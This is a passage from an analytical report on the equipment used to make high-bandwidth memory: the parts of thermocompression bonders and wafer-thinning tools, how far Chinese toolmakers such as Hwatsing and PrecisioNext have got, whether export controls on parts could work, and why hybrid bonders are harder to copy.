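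### Spindles, chucks and grinding wheels

A grinder's spindle turns the wheel and holds it at the right angle while the wheel presses on the wafer. In an air-bearing spindle, the shaft floats on a thin film of compressed air, so there are no balls or rollers to wear out or shake the wheel. Keeping the film stiff is difficult. If the bearing is 200 millimetres across, a difference of 1.3 micrometres between the air gaps on its two sides would tilt the wheel enough to make the wafer 1 micrometre thicker or thinner at the centre than at the edge.

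Spindles with rolling bearings are easier to find, but they vibrate more and would probably leave deeper cracks in the silicon. Circuit-board factories use many air-bearing spindles to drill holes, but those are small and fast, and a wafer grinder needs a larger, stiffer one. Fewer suppliers make that kind, and a buyer would have fewer plausible excuses for ordering it.

One of those suppliers, the British air-bearing spindle maker Loadpoint Bearings, already belongs to a Chinese company. *2025 年半年度报告* (2025), the half-year report of the toolmaker 光力科技 (GL Tech), lists Loadpoint as a wholly owned subsidiary. The British government could block Loadpoint's exports, but GL Tech has presumably had access to its designs for years. That makes the spindle a weaker chokepoint than a count of supplier countries would suggest, though it doesn't prove that GL Tech could make a spindle for HBM wafers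 in China.

The wafer sits on a porous vacuum chuck, a ceramic plate full of tiny holes through which a pump sucks the wafer flat. Kyocera and NTK Ceratec, both Japanese, make precision ceramics of this kind. The pores must be evenly distributed, or the plate will hold some areas of the wafer more firmly than others. The plate doesn't have to arrive perfectly flat, because the grinder can grind it to shape before use. China has firms that make other technical ceramics for chip factories. Chongqing Genori, for example, sells alumina and silicon carbide parts for the vacuum chambers of chipmaking and display tools, according to its share prospectus. Making porous chucks takes some of the same skills.

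The grinding wheels are consumable. They hold diamond grit in a resin, ceramic or metal bond, which has to wear away at the right speed. If the bond is too hard, the diamonds go blunt and the wheel presses harder on the wafer, and if it is too soft, the wheel wears out quickly. DISCO and Asahi Diamond in Japan and Saint-Gobain in France make wafer-thinning wheels. China makes most of the world's synthetic industrial diamond, and its Zhengzhou Research Institute for Abrasives and Grinding also sells wafer-thinning wheels.

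The quality of the fine wheel matters more than the quality of the coarse one. If the fine wheel leaves cracks one micrometre deeper, the polisher has to remove another micrometre, which takes longer and can make the wafer less even.

### Ranking the parts

The table ranks the parts from hardest to easiest to replace by three tests: how many firms can make the part, how much worse a substitute would perform, and how easily a buyer could claim to need the part for something else. The order is a rough judgement based on what each part has to do. There seems to be no published teardown of a modern TC bonder or grinder that would settle the order.

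| Part | Capable suppliers | Cost of using a substitute | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast ceramic heater | Few | Slower cycles, more frequent replacement | Display assembly, chip testing |
| Large air-bearing spindle | Few, one of them Chinese-owned | Deeper damage, less even wafers | Precision machining, optics |
| Fine grinding wheel | Several, some Chinese | More polishing, more breakage | Thinning ordinary chips |
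| Position encoder | Several at the top end | Small after calibration | Machine tools, measuring machines |
| Porous vacuum chuck | Several | Small if the pores are even | Handling glass and other wafers |
| Motion controller | Many, some Chinese | Slightly lower output | Robots, machine tools |
| Linear motor and stage | Many, some Chinese | Slightly lower output | Machine tools, displays |
| Camera and lens | Many, some Chinese | Very small | Inspection, medical devices |
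| Force sensor | Many, some Chinese | Very small | Scales, medical devices |

The ranking would be different for hybrid bonders. An encoder error of 100 nanometres is trivial in a TC bonder but could use up the entire tolerance of a hybrid bonder that aligns to 100 nanometres.

### What toolmakers disclose about their suppliers

Toolmakers that sell shares to the public have to describe what they buy, but their filings give only limited evidence of how much they depend on foreign parts. According to a prospectus published in the China Securities Journal (2023), a Chinese maker of packaging and testing machines buys as many as ten thousand different materials and parts. In the first half of 2022 it spent 30.5 million yuan, or 25.33% of its purchases, on electrical items, a category that includes sensors, motors, motor drives and pumps. Rails and lead screws fall under transmission parts, and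 circuit boards under control parts. These categories mix hard-to-replace parts with wires and connectors, and they don't distinguish foreign parts from Chinese ones.

A Chinese maker of plasma-treatment machines, which clean and activate surfaces, spreads its purchases fairly widely. The company reports in its 2026 draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing that its five largest suppliers accounted for 25.9% of purchases in 2023, 30.7% in 2024 and 28.2% in 2025. The largest never accounted for more than 10.7%. The company is a toolmaker of modest size, with revenue of 176 million yuan in 2025, but it doesn't make bonders.

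A toolmaker that spreads its spending across many suppliers can still depend on one of them, because a part can be both cheap and essential. If a bonder had $600,000 of purchased parts, including two heaters at $3,000 each, the heater supplier would receive 1% of the toolmaker's spending and probably wouldn't be among its five largest suppliers. The bonder still wouldn't work without the heaters. A better disclosure would list the parts with only one approved supplier, along with that supplier's country and the time needed to qualify another.

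The plasma toolmaker warns investors that replacing a supplier could take a long time, that it might not find a suitable replacement, and that changes in materials could make its products substandard. Prospectuses routinely list a wide range of possible risks, so these warnings are weak evidence about the company itself. But they describe a real problem for any toolmaker that switches heaters after a customer has approved its machine, because the customer may want to repeat its trials even if the new heater has the same specifications.

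### Could a government control the parts?

A heater for a bonder looks much like a heater for a display machine, so a control on parts would have to depend on who is buying them and why. Some American export controls already work this way. According to the plasma toolmaker's prospectus, one rule requires a licence for certain items if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use them to make semiconductors. The obvious way for a state to evade such a control would be to have a display company or a machine-tool maker place the order.

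Screening orders for suspicious buyers would also produce many false alarms for parts with many civilian buyers. In a hypothetical example, civilian firms in a country place 10,000 orders a year for precision encoders, and a secret bonder programme places 20. A screening rule that catches 80% of the programme's orders and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones would flag 16 real cases and 200 innocent ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. If civilian firms placed only 200 orders a year for fast ceramic heaters, and the programme again placed 20, the same rule would flag 16 real cases and 4 innocent ones. This is why a control should concentrate on parts with few other buyers and leave encoders and cameras alone.

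The best argument for controlling parts is that a copied tool can still depend on foreign suppliers. A state's domestic bonder might use a heater from Japan and encoders from Germany. If those governments cut off supplies without warning, the toolmaker would have to find substitutes, redesign the machine around them and perhaps repeat trials with its customers. Heaters and grinding wheels also wear out, so the cut-off would affect machines already in use. A cut-off would work best against a state that had assumed it could keep buying the parts.

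A state planning to break a treaty would probably stockpile heaters and spindles instead of learning to make them. If it had 300 bonders, about a year's worth of world sales, with two heads each, and replaced every heater twice a year, it would use 6,000 heaters in five years. If each is a ceramic plate 30 millimetres square and 4 millimetres thick, they would take up about 22 litres and weigh about 70 kilograms. Spindles are bulkier, but they last longer because their moving parts don't touch in normal use, and the state could also take them from old grinders.

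Controlling these parts would also require more governments to cooperate than controlling the finished machines. The suppliers named above are in Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Switzerland, the United States, Israel and Singapore, as well as China. A treaty could include all of these governments, but each additional country makes enforcement harder, and a single uncontrolled supplier could be enough to defeat the control.

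Given these objections, none of the parts is clearly too hard to replace. The heater comes closest for bonders, and the large spindle for grinders. Suddenly losing the supply of either might delay an unprepared programme by months, perhaps longer if the domestic replacements kept failing. It seems unlikely to stop a state that had stockpiled parts and would accept lower output. This judgement would change if a teardown or a toolmaker's records showed that no substitute heater could withstand production use.

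The skill of making the parts work together may be scarcer than the parts. Securities Daily's *混合键合设备国产化驶入快车道* (2026) reports that NAURA, a large Chinese toolmaker, plans to pay 405 million yuan for a young hybrid-bonder company. The article describes the company's key technology as optical alignment, motion control, and algorithms that compensate for errors. Market shares also suggest that this skill is scarce. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that between 2019 and 2024 Chinese firms gained share in handlers and probers, which move and position chips for testing, but lost it in the category that includes bonders. Handlers and probers also need stages, encoders and controllers, which Chinese toolmakers could generally import during those years, so a shortage of parts is unlikely to explain why they fell behind in bonders.

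## How far have Chinese makers of thermocompression bonders and thinning tools got?

China has got further with thinning tools than with TC bonders. Hwatsing, a toolmaker in Tianjin, sells thinning tools that Chinese memory makers and packaging firms have tested and then ordered in batches. The best-documented Chinese TC bonder comes from PrecisioNext, a firm in Dongguan. It has made samples for customers, but the only evidence for this is the firm's own press releases.

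The best way to judge a toolmaker's progress is by what its customers have done. A repeat order is much stronger evidence than a trial, because the customer has used the machine and still wants another. The next stage is a fleet of dozens or hundreds of machines in daily use. ASMPT, which already had a fleet of more than 500 TC bonders, won orders for over 50 more in August 2026, as Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for more than 50 chip-to-substrate bonding tools* (2026) reports.

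### Hwatsing's thinning tools

The Tianjin city government and Tsinghua Holdings, a company owned by Tsinghua University, founded Hwatsing in 2013. According to CSET, the firm grew out of research that began at the university in 2000. It mainly makes chemical mechanical planarization (CMP) tools, which polish wafers flat dozens of times during chipmaking, and had shipped more than 1,000 of them by April 2026. Thinning involves grinding, polishing and cleaning wafers, so Hwatsing already had much of the necessary skill when it started making thinning tools, as well as customers who knew its machines.

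The best source on Hwatsing's thinning tools is the company's June 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Hwatsing wanted to raise up to 3.8 billion yuan (over $500 million), partly for a new factory, and the exchange asked whether it could sell what the factory would make. Hwatsing therefore had a reason to make demand look strong. But its underwriter, lawyers and accountants all worked on the reply, and a false statement to the exchange is much riskier than an exaggerated press release.

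Hwatsing lists three thinning models in volume production. One grinds, polishes and cleans the wafer in a single machine, another grinds the wafer and mounts it on tape, and the third is a grinder for advanced memory. Customers began approving these tools in 2023 and placing batch orders in 2025. Hwatsing describes the buyers as leading Chinese memory makers and packaging firms but doesn't name them. It names two companies that are still running trials, Wuyuan Semiconductor and the Wuhan foundry XMC. XMC has been developing its own HBM packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (2026).

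Hwatsing's sales figures fit this history. It reported no revenue from thinning and related grinding and cutting tools in 2023, 31 million yuan in 2024, 121 million in 2025 and 92 million in the first quarter of 2026. At the end of May 2026 it had unfilled orders worth 603 million yuan for these tools, including 39 thinning tools.

Hwatsing had shipped only a little over 20 thinning tools by then. The exact number is unclear because its 2025 annual report, published in April, gives "more than 20" for the combined grinding and polishing machine alone, while the June reply gives the same figure for thinning tools in general. The annual report also says that several leading customers had placed repeat orders for the combined machine. Hwatsing is therefore well past customer trials and is starting to build an installed base.

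Hwatsing's share of the market is still small. According to the reply, Chinese spending on thinning tools was about 3 billion yuan in 2025, so Hwatsing's 121 million yuan was about 4% of that, or less excluding its other grinding and cutting tools. The company says it ranks third in China, behind the Japanese firms DISCO and Tokyo Seimitsu (which sells under the ACCRETECH name). If the third-largest supplier has only 4%, those two firms probably have most of the rest.

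The 39 thinning tools ordered would cost at most about 15.5 million yuan each, or a little over $2 million, if they accounted for the whole 603 million yuan. At that price, 3 billion yuan would buy about 190 machines, and more if the Japanese ones are cheaper. Chinese factories may therefore have bought nearly ten times as many thinning tools in 2025 as Hwatsing had ever shipped.

The reply is less useful on performance. It says thinning tools can take a stacked wafer below 5 micrometres, with thickness varying by no more than 0.2 micrometres, but this describes the type of equipment and isn't a test result for a particular Hwatsing model. The company claims submicrometre precision for its memory grinder and calls its throughput industry-leading, but doesn't say how many wafers it thins per hour. The orders are better evidence that the tools are good enough, since HBM dies are around 40 micrometres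 thick and don't need to be thinned to anywhere near 5.

### Could Hwatsing make many more?

Hwatsing can make up to about 72 thinning tools a year. Its workers assemble and test each machine at a workstation, so floor space is the main limit, and the company could raise output fairly easily with more room and staff. It forecasts shipments of more than 120 a year once the new factory opens in 2028. That forecast is weaker evidence than the orders, because it is part of the company's case for raising money.

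Even with a finished design and willing customers, Hwatsing still takes about eight to twelve months from first ordering parts to delivering a machine. Gathering the parts takes four to six months, and some take longer than six months to arrive. Building the machine normally takes another three to five months, though crowded workshops have stretched this to four to six. A government might shorten the total time by stockpiling parts or having suppliers serve Hwatsing first.

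Hwatsing's supply of parts could also be vulnerable. According to the reply, the company is still designing its own spindles and grinding wheels, as part of a project to replace foreign parts with Chinese ones. The current suppliers aren't named, but the project suggests that Hwatsing still relies on foreign sources for some parts. The United States put Hwatsing on the Entity List in December 2024, and its revenue from thinning and related tools almost quadrupled the next year. So the listing didn't stop Hwatsing from building machines, but the company may have been using parts it had already bought, and Japanese or European suppliers may have kept selling to it.

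A state could easily afford to develop tools like these. Hwatsing plans to spend about 730 million yuan (roughly $100 million) over five years on wages, materials and equipment for its next generation of packaging tools. The programme covers new thinning tools and machines that trim the wafer's rim before grinding. Several customers are already testing an earlier version of the trimming machines. The programme would employ at most 260 research staff at a time.

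Hwatsing took about two years to get from its first customer approvals to batch orders. This is the most reliable interval in the Chinese record, but it leaves out the company's years of design work before 2023 and its decade of experience with CMP tools. A new firm would probably take longer. A firm whose customers had no other supplier might take less time, because those customers would have to order before they were fully satisfied.

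Much less is known about other Chinese makers of thinning tools. TrendForce's *China Memory Expansion Lifts Domestic Equipment Suppliers* (2026) names JSG as one, which shows at most that JSG has a product. The article gives no model, customer or date, and its source for the name is an analyst's column on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

Chinese firms also make the machines that glue a wafer to its carrier before grinding and detach it afterwards. *Bonding and HBM equipment situation*, a post on a defence forum that seems to be a translated broker's note from about 2024, lists a gluing machine and a detaching machine from Maxwell. According to the post, the detaching machine uses a laser and can handle badly warped wafers. The post names no customers, and parts of its text are garbled. For example, it gives one machine's accuracy in units per hour.

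### PrecisioNext's TC bonder

In August 2025 PrecisioNext announced that its Loong bonder had completed a sample test for CoWoS-L, a version of TSMC's packaging method that uses small silicon bridges in place of a single large interposer. In the press release, carried by EIN Presswire, PrecisioNext called this a first for a Chinese TC bonder. The company didn't name the customer or say how many samples it made, how many worked, or how long the machine ran. The test may well have happened, but a successful test would show only that the machine can make some good joints.

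PrecisioNext's specifications are plausible for a first machine. The company claims a placement accuracy of ±1 micrometre, which would meet the 1.5-micrometre requirement for CoWoS, and says the machine can handle chips up to 130 millimetres square. The machine heats at 150 °C per second and cools at 50 °C per second, compared with 200 and 100 for Besi's 8800.

Those rates cast doubt on the release's claim that the Loong has 25% higher throughput than its international rivals. The Loong would take a third longer than Besi's machine to heat through the same range and twice as long to cool. If heating and cooling make up 40% and 31% of the cycle, as in Kulicke & Soffa's example, the whole cycle would take about 44% longer. The claim could still be true if the Loong has more bond heads or saves time elsewhere, but the release doesn't say how many dies the machine bonds per hour or which rivals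 it beats.

In the release, PrecisioNext also argued that China needed its machine because the country's CoWoS lines depended entirely on imported equipment. If the claim about imports was accurate, no Chinese TC bonder, including PrecisioNext's own, was in production use on those lines in August 2025.

Two months later the company launched a second model, the Loong Advance, which cleans the metal with formic acid and has a claimed accuracy of ±0.5 micrometres. *PrecisioNext Launches New Generation Fluxless TCB Equipment* (2025), a company announcement carried by Photonics Online, doesn't specify whether this figure is for glass test dies or for real dies after bonding. The difference can be large, since Kulicke & Soffa's machine was only half as accurate with real dies as with glass ones in 2015. The announcement is mainly about optical components for data centres and lists HBM and CoWoS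 as other uses.

According to the same announcement, PrecisioNext had completed "TCB prototyping" for more than ten customers. The company offers prototyping as a service alongside process development and equipment, so this probably means that it bonded sample chips sent in by customers, who would not have needed to install a bonder.

PrecisioNext says it already supplies large quantities of a different die bonder to the world's largest maker of optical modules, which it doesn't name. It could have announced repeat orders for the Loong without naming the buyer too, so the lack of any such claim suggests that in October 2025 the Loong was somewhere between a prototype and a proper customer trial. If the die bonder sales are real, the company would at least have gained experience in building precise machines in quantity.

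### Other possible makers of TC bonders

*Bonding and HBM equipment situation* describes a die bonder from a firm it calls Weijian Intelligent that is accurate to 1.5 micrometres and supports thermocompression. It says the machine is already in mass production. The post doesn't say what Weijian's customers make, and a precise die bonder with a heated head can assemble lasers or sensors as well as stack memory. If the mass-production claim were true and the customers were stacking memory, Weijian would be ahead of PrecisioNext.

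According to the same post, Huafeng Technology has a flip-chip bonder that places up to 8,000 dies an hour to within 5 micrometres, and the firm serves TSMC and other leading packaging companies. That placement error is over three times what CoWoS allows. But a TC bonder programme could start from a simpler machine like this one, so China seems to have that foundation.

Lists of Chinese bonders can be misleading because "thermocompression" also describes a way of joining whole wafers. For example, a machine from the direct-imaging firm CFMEE presses wafers together with up to 100,000 newtons, about 200 times the maximum force of Besi's newer TC bonder, but it can't pick up a single die and stack it on another.

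Tom's Hardware, citing the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, names Maxwell and U-Precision among the firms developing HBM assembly tools. Maxwell's machine is a hybrid bonder, and Tom's Hardware says it is unclear what U-Precision offers for HBM or whether it sells anything commercially. Neither report is evidence that either firm has a TC bonder, though either could have one it hasn't publicised, since toolmakers sometimes work with one customer for years before announcing a product.

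| Firm and tool | Dated record | Published performance | Customers | Stage reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwatsing, thinning tools | Founded 2013, approvals from 2023, batch orders from 2025 | Submicrometre precision, no hourly output | Unnamed memory makers and packagers, trials at XMC and Wuyuan | Repeat orders | Good: exchange filing |
| JSG, thinning tools | Named in April 2026 | None | None named | Unknown | Poor: TrendForce, from a Zhihu column |
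| PrecisioNext, TC bonders | Sample test claimed in August 2025, second model in October | ±1 µm, then ±0.5 µm, no hourly output | More than ten, unnamed | Samples for customers | Weak: company releases |
| Weijian, die bonder | About 2024 | 1.5 µm | None named | Volume production claimed, use unclear | Poor: forum post |
| Maxwell, temporary bonding tools | About 2024 | No comparable figures | None named | Unknown | Poor: forum post |
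| U-Precision, HBM tools of an unknown type | Named in 2026 | None | None named | Unknown | Weak: Tom's Hardware |

### Why national averages say little about bonders

The China Semiconductor Industry Association says that the overall share of equipment used in Chinese chipmaking that is made in China rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, beating a target of 30% (TrendForce, *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%*, 2026). Analysts quoted by Nikkei put the share lower, at 20–30%, up from about 10% three years earlier (TrendForce, *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20*, 2026).

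The two estimates may measure different things. If a factory has 100 machines, 10 of them Chinese, and buys 20 more, half of them Chinese, then Chinese machines are 50% of its purchases but 17% of the machines it uses. Counting money instead of machines would also change the figure. An industry association also has some reason to announce that the country has beaten its target. But both estimates show rapid growth, and that trend is probably real.

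The Chinese share varies widely by type of tool. The first TrendForce article puts it above 40% for etching and thin-film deposition tools, at 25% for measuring tools and at 18% for lithography. Hwatsing's reply cites estimates of under 20% for ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon, and under 5% for implanters used in advanced processes.

An average across tool types can be misleading, as Hwatsing's sales show. In 2025 the company sold 3.8 billion yuan of CMP tools, about 40% of a Chinese market that the trade body SEMI had forecast at $1.25 billion. Its share in thinning tools was at most 4%, even though they require similar skills and it sells to many of the same customers.

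Chinese chipmakers also spend too little on TC bonders to affect the average much. If they spent $40 billion a year on tools, including $100 million on TC bonders, replacing every imported bonder with a Chinese one would raise the average by only a quarter of a percentage point. The average could reach 60% even if every bonder still came from South Korea or Singapore.

CSET found that Chinese firms' share of the world market for "advanced packaging tools" rose four percentage points between 2019 and 2024, to 7%. But this category covers only wafer-processing tools adapted for packaging, such as etchers and deposition machines. CSET counts TC bonders among ordinary bonding tools, the group in which China lost share.

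The government's purchasing rules have the same weakness. Unnamed sources cited by TrendForce say that by the end of 2025 the authorities required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. If the rule applies to a factory's equipment as a whole, a memory maker could comply by buying Chinese etchers and furnaces and still import all its bonders. Reuters reported that Chinese tools may make up more than half the equipment in one new memory factory, but that figure doesn't show who made its bonders.

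### What continued imports do to Chinese toolmakers

Chinese customers can still look abroad for TC bonders. In March 2026, more than a year after the American controls of December 2024, Hanmi was openly looking for Chinese buyers and took two new models to the SEMICON China trade fair in Shanghai. One bonds chips up to 40 millimetres square to wafers, and the other handles larger interposers and substrates, according to ZDNet Korea. Hanmi also said it would soon supply a Chinese foundry, but that announcement doesn't show that any machine reached China. At the same fair, NAURA presented a hybrid bonder, according to TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026).

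By contrast, PrecisioNext said in an August 2025 release that ASMPT had stopped shipping TC bonders to some Chinese customers and that Besi was restricting access to another kind of bonder. PrecisioNext had an obvious interest in making foreign suppliers look unreliable. If its account was right, the supply of foreign bonders was patchy, and some Chinese customers already had a strong reason to try a domestic machine.

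A customer that can buy from Hanmi has little reason to risk an unproven bonder. A machine that makes nearly 700,000 bonds a month can build about 87,000 eight-die stacks. If each stack is worth $100 and the new bonder ruins one more in every hundred, the customer loses about $87,000 a month, or just over $1 million a year. That is close to the price of an advanced TC bonder, so even a free machine could be a bad deal. If Hanmi stopped selling, the customer would probably accept the extra losses from a Chinese bonder because the alternative would be no bonder at all.

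Chinese bonder makers therefore lose experience as well as revenue to imports. PrecisioNext can bond samples for many customers without learning how its heaters behave after several million cycles.

Imported machines also help by giving Chinese engineers a benchmark. A memory maker with a working line of Hanmi bonders can run the same wafers through a Hanmi machine and a Chinese one and compare the results. If only the Chinese machine's stacks fail, the bonder is the likely cause. Without a working line, the fault could lie in the dies, the solder, the film or the bonder, and engineers might spend months finding it. The memory maker can also work out temperatures, forces and timings on the imported machine, which gives the Chinese toolmaker a clear target.

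It is hard to say which effect is larger. Chinese TC bonders may have progressed slowly because demand was lacking, in which case a cut-off would speed up their development considerably. That explanation fits thinning tools less well, because Hwatsing won batch orders despite competition from DISCO and Tokyo Seimitsu, which were still the largest suppliers in China. Hwatsing had the advantage of selling to factories that already used its CMP tools and had its service engineers on site. No Chinese bonder maker is known to have comparable relationships with memory makers, and building such relationships could take a newcomer years unless the government told the memory makers to cooperate.

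## Are hybrid bonders harder to copy than thermocompression bonders?

Hybrid bonders are probably harder to copy, mainly because they join surfaces that must be almost perfectly clean and flat. Accurate placement is a smaller obstacle for memory than toolmakers' specifications suggest. China has years of experience in joining whole wafers this way, but HBM would probably need machines that place single dies, and there is only recent, limited evidence that Chinese firms can supply those in volume.

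### How copper joins copper without solder

Much of the work happens before the wafers reach the bonder. The manufacturer coats each wafer with an insulator, usually silicon dioxide or silicon carbonitride, and sets copper pads into it. A polisher then flattens the surface. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) puts the permitted variation in the insulator's height at about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. The copper must sit a few nanometres below the insulator.

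The copper pads sit below the surface of the insulator because they expand when heated. Warming a pad 2 micrometres deep from room temperature to 300 °C would make it about 9 nanometres taller if it could expand freely, and it rises somewhat more because the insulator stops it from spreading sideways. The pads never meet if the polisher removes too much copper, and the swelling copper can force the insulators apart if it removes too little (Chen and Gupta, 2025). The standard case in *YAP+*, their mathematical model of hybrid bonding yield, has pads 10 nanometres below the surface, with a standard deviation of just 1 nanometre.

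Polishing tends to hollow out the copper, a fault called dishing. Chip designers reduce it by scattering unconnected dummy pads across the die, so that the polished surface has a similar mix of copper and insulator everywhere. A toolmaker can't perfect the process alone, because the memory maker may have to change its chip layout.

After polishing, a plasma breaks chemical bonds in the top layer of insulator and makes it reactive. A rinse in very pure water removes loose particles and leaves a thin layer of water-derived molecules that helps the surfaces stick. The bonder then aligns the two pieces and brings them together at room temperature, and weak forces between molecules hold them in place without glue.

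Finally, a furnace heats the bonded pieces to between 200 and 300 °C. Strong chemical bonds form across the insulator, while the copper pads swell until they touch and fuse. In HBM, this heat can damage the finished DRAM. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, says process control and cost could also delay hybrid bonding beyond HBM5, the first generation expected to use it.

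Leaving the heating to a furnace makes a hybrid bonder simpler in one way. It doesn't have to melt solder under each die, so it doesn't need the fast ceramic heater that is among the hardest parts of a TC bonder to replace. Hybrid bonders are also fairly fast. Besi rates its current ones at nearly 2,000 dies an hour, compared with up to 2,500 for its newer TC bonder.

### Why one particle can ruin a bond

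A particle 1 micrometre thick is usually harmless in thermocompression bonding, because the solder bumps are many times taller and melt around small irregularities. In hybrid bonding, the same particle holds two stiff, flat surfaces apart. Silicon can't bend sharply enough to close around it, which leaves a gap far wider than the particle.

Chen and Gupta estimate the size of this gap with a formula fitted to earlier measurements. For a single die, it is approximately:

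radius of the gap in micrometres ≈ 230 × √(thickness of the particle in micrometres)

A particle 1 micrometre thick opens a gap about 460 micrometres across. If the copper pads are 18 micrometres apart, the gap covers about 500 of them. Even a particle 0.1 micrometres thick opens a gap about 145 micrometres across. The gaps may be smaller in HBM, whose thin dies bend more easily than full wafers, but they would still be much larger than a pad.

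Stacking makes the problem worse. Chen and Gupta use a density of 0.1 particles per square centimetre for a very clean process. A die of one square centimetre then has about a 90% chance of bonding without a particle. For a stack with sixteen such bonds, the chance that all of them escape is only about 20%:

e^(−16 × 0.1) ≈ 0.20

With ten times fewer particles, the figure rises to 85%, and with ten times more, it falls to almost zero. The real losses would be lower, since some particles land among dummy pads and designers can add spare connections, but the comparison shows how strongly yield depends on cleanliness. SK hynix's Jaesik Lee made the same point about tall stacks at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, saying that bonding 16 or 20 layers is "very different from the one-layer stacking", according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

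Chen and Gupta say that hybrid bonding typically needs a Class 1 clean room or better, the standard of the factories that print circuits. Class 1 means no more than one particle of half a micrometre or larger in each cubic foot of air. Even in a clean room, cutting wafers, grinding them and picking up dies all create particles. Any moving part in the bonder can also create them, so a toolmaker has to design the bonder's motors, cables and grippers to shed almost nothing.

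Hybrid bonders also have to be built in a clean workshop. ZDNet Korea reports that Hanmi is spending 100 billion won (about $70 million) on a hybrid bonder factory with a Class 100 clean room, which it aims to finish in the first half of 2027. To make hybrid bonders, a firm that builds ordinary die bonders would need new premises and different working habits as well as a new design.

### How accurate does the bonder have to be?

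Hybrid bonders for HBM have much tighter specifications than TC bonders. The Korea Herald's *Hanwha Semitech unveils 2nd-generation hybrid bonder* gives the positioning error of the South Korean company's machine as 100 nanometres, and Besi is aiming for 50 nanometres with its next generation.

The square-root rule used earlier for the TC bonder shows what this requires. If five independent errors are equal and together come to 0.1 micrometres, each can be only about 45 nanometres:

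√(5 × 45²) ≈ 100 nm

The imaginary TC bonder had errors of 500 to 800 nanometres, so a designer would have to make each one 11 to 18 times smaller to meet the 45-nanometre allowances. For a die 10 millimetres square, a rotation of less than 0.0004° would use up one of these allowances. So would a temperature difference of about 3.5 °C between the die and the wafer, or a temperature change of less than 0.01 °C in a metre of cast-iron frame. However, hybrid bonding joins the die and wafer at room temperature, which removes the TC bonder's largest error, caused by heating the die by hundreds of degrees.

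But a state that only wanted HBM might not need an accuracy of 0.1 micrometres. Chen and Gupta repeat a recommendation to keep total misalignment within half the width of the lower pad. SK hynix expects hybrid bonding to bring the spacing of HBM connections below 18 micrometres. At a spacing just under that, pads 4 micrometres wide would fit easily, and the recommendation would allow an error of 2 micrometres, which ordinary TC bonders already achieve. Toolmakers probably aim for much greater accuracy because they also sell to makers of logic chips. TSMC already spaces its hybrid bonds 6 micrometres apart and plans to reach 4.5 by 2029.

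This shortcut may not work. Larger pads are harder to polish evenly, the recommendation covers only the quality of the joint and not a memory maker's other possible requirements, and there is no public record of anyone making HBM with such a crude hybrid bonder. Still, accuracy is the requirement a determined state could most easily relax by changing the chip design, whereas it couldn't relax cleanliness that way.

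### Bonding whole wafers and bonding single dies

Joining two whole wafers (wafer-to-wafer bonding) is more precise than placing single dies on a wafer (die-to-wafer bonding). At a conference in May 2026, the Belgian research centre imec and the Austrian toolmaker EV Group presented bonded wafers with copper pads 200 nanometres apart. Every die on the 300-millimetre wafer was aligned to within 40 nanometres, according to AZoBuild's *Imec and EV Group Demonstrate Wafer-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding* (2026). The best die-to-wafer result at the same conference had pads 1,000 nanometres apart.

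The wafer-to-wafer method suits products with few layers or very high yields. If 95% of the dies on each wafer work, about 90% of two-layer chips will contain only good dies. With sixteen layers, the share falls to 44%. Even if 99% of the dies work, it is only 85%. These figures exclude faults from the bonding itself. Memory makers can repair some faulty DRAM dies with spare rows and columns, but even a small share of dies beyond repair would spoil many tall stacks.

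HBM makers prefer single, tested dies because stacking whole wafers wastes good DRAM. Laser Focus World (2026) reports that EV Group divides the market into wafer-to-wafer bonding for flash memory and future DRAM, and die-to-wafer bonding for HBM and for processors built from several dies. A state short of HBM might accept the waste of stacking whole wafers, but it would probably also be short of DRAM.

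Experience bonding whole wafers helps with bonding single dies, since both need the same polishing, plasma treatment and furnace. But a toolmaker must still learn to pick up a die 50 micrometres thick and place it without leaving a particle, thousands of times an hour. Cutting the wafer into dies also adds a dirty step just before bonding, when the surface has to be cleanest.

### Why the whole production line matters

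A hybrid bonder that works perfectly can still make bad stacks if the polisher leaves the copper 10 nanometres too low. The customer therefore has to qualify the polisher, the plasma and cleaning equipment, the bonder, the furnace and the measuring tools together. Hanmi is working with other South Korean firms on plasma treatment, cleaning and deposition. Besi works with Applied Materials, and their Kinex system combines surface preparation, bonding and measurement in one machine. Tom's Hardware reports an unconfirmed industry claim that SK hynix ordered one production line of Applied Materials and Besi tools for about 20 billion won ($15 million), which would be at least four times the price of a Hanmi TC bonder.

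Faults are also hard to find after bonding because they lie between two pieces of silicon. EV Group (2025) sells a machine that only measures how well every die lines up. TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026), citing the Korean press, reports that Samsung is bringing in ultrasound and X-ray inspection tools to look for gaps. China still imports most of its measuring tools. Without good measuring tools, engineers would have to finish a stack and test it electrically to learn that an early step had failed.

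Besi's large market share is further, though not very strong, evidence that hybrid bonders are hard to copy. Analysts at the Chinese broker Dongxing Securities put its share of the world hybrid bonder market at about 70%, according to 张 (2026), in *设备龙头北方华创4.05亿收购诺合键维，先进封装布局提速*. Hanmi has about the same share of the HBM bonder market, yet several other firms can make TC bonders. Besi's share may mostly reflect an early start in a market that is still small.

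### China's head start with whole wafers

China's best reason for optimism is the experience of YMTC, a flash memory maker in Wuhan. YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and the circuits that control them on another, then joins the two wafers by hybrid bonding. It announced this design, called Xtacking, in 2018 and began volume production in 2019. It has therefore used hybrid bonding in volume production for about seven years, longer than any company has used it for HBM. In 2025 the South Korean press reported that Samsung had licensed YMTC's bonding patents for its own flash memory.

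YMTC gained this experience by using bonders, not making them. It presumably started with imported machines, since no Chinese firm was known to sell a suitable one in 2019. Flash memory made this way also needs only one bond per chip. But YMTC's engineers know what good surfaces look like and which faults matter, and Chinese toolmakers can use its working line as a benchmark. XMC, YMTC's sister company, is developing its own HBM packaging and may be able to get this knowledge easily.

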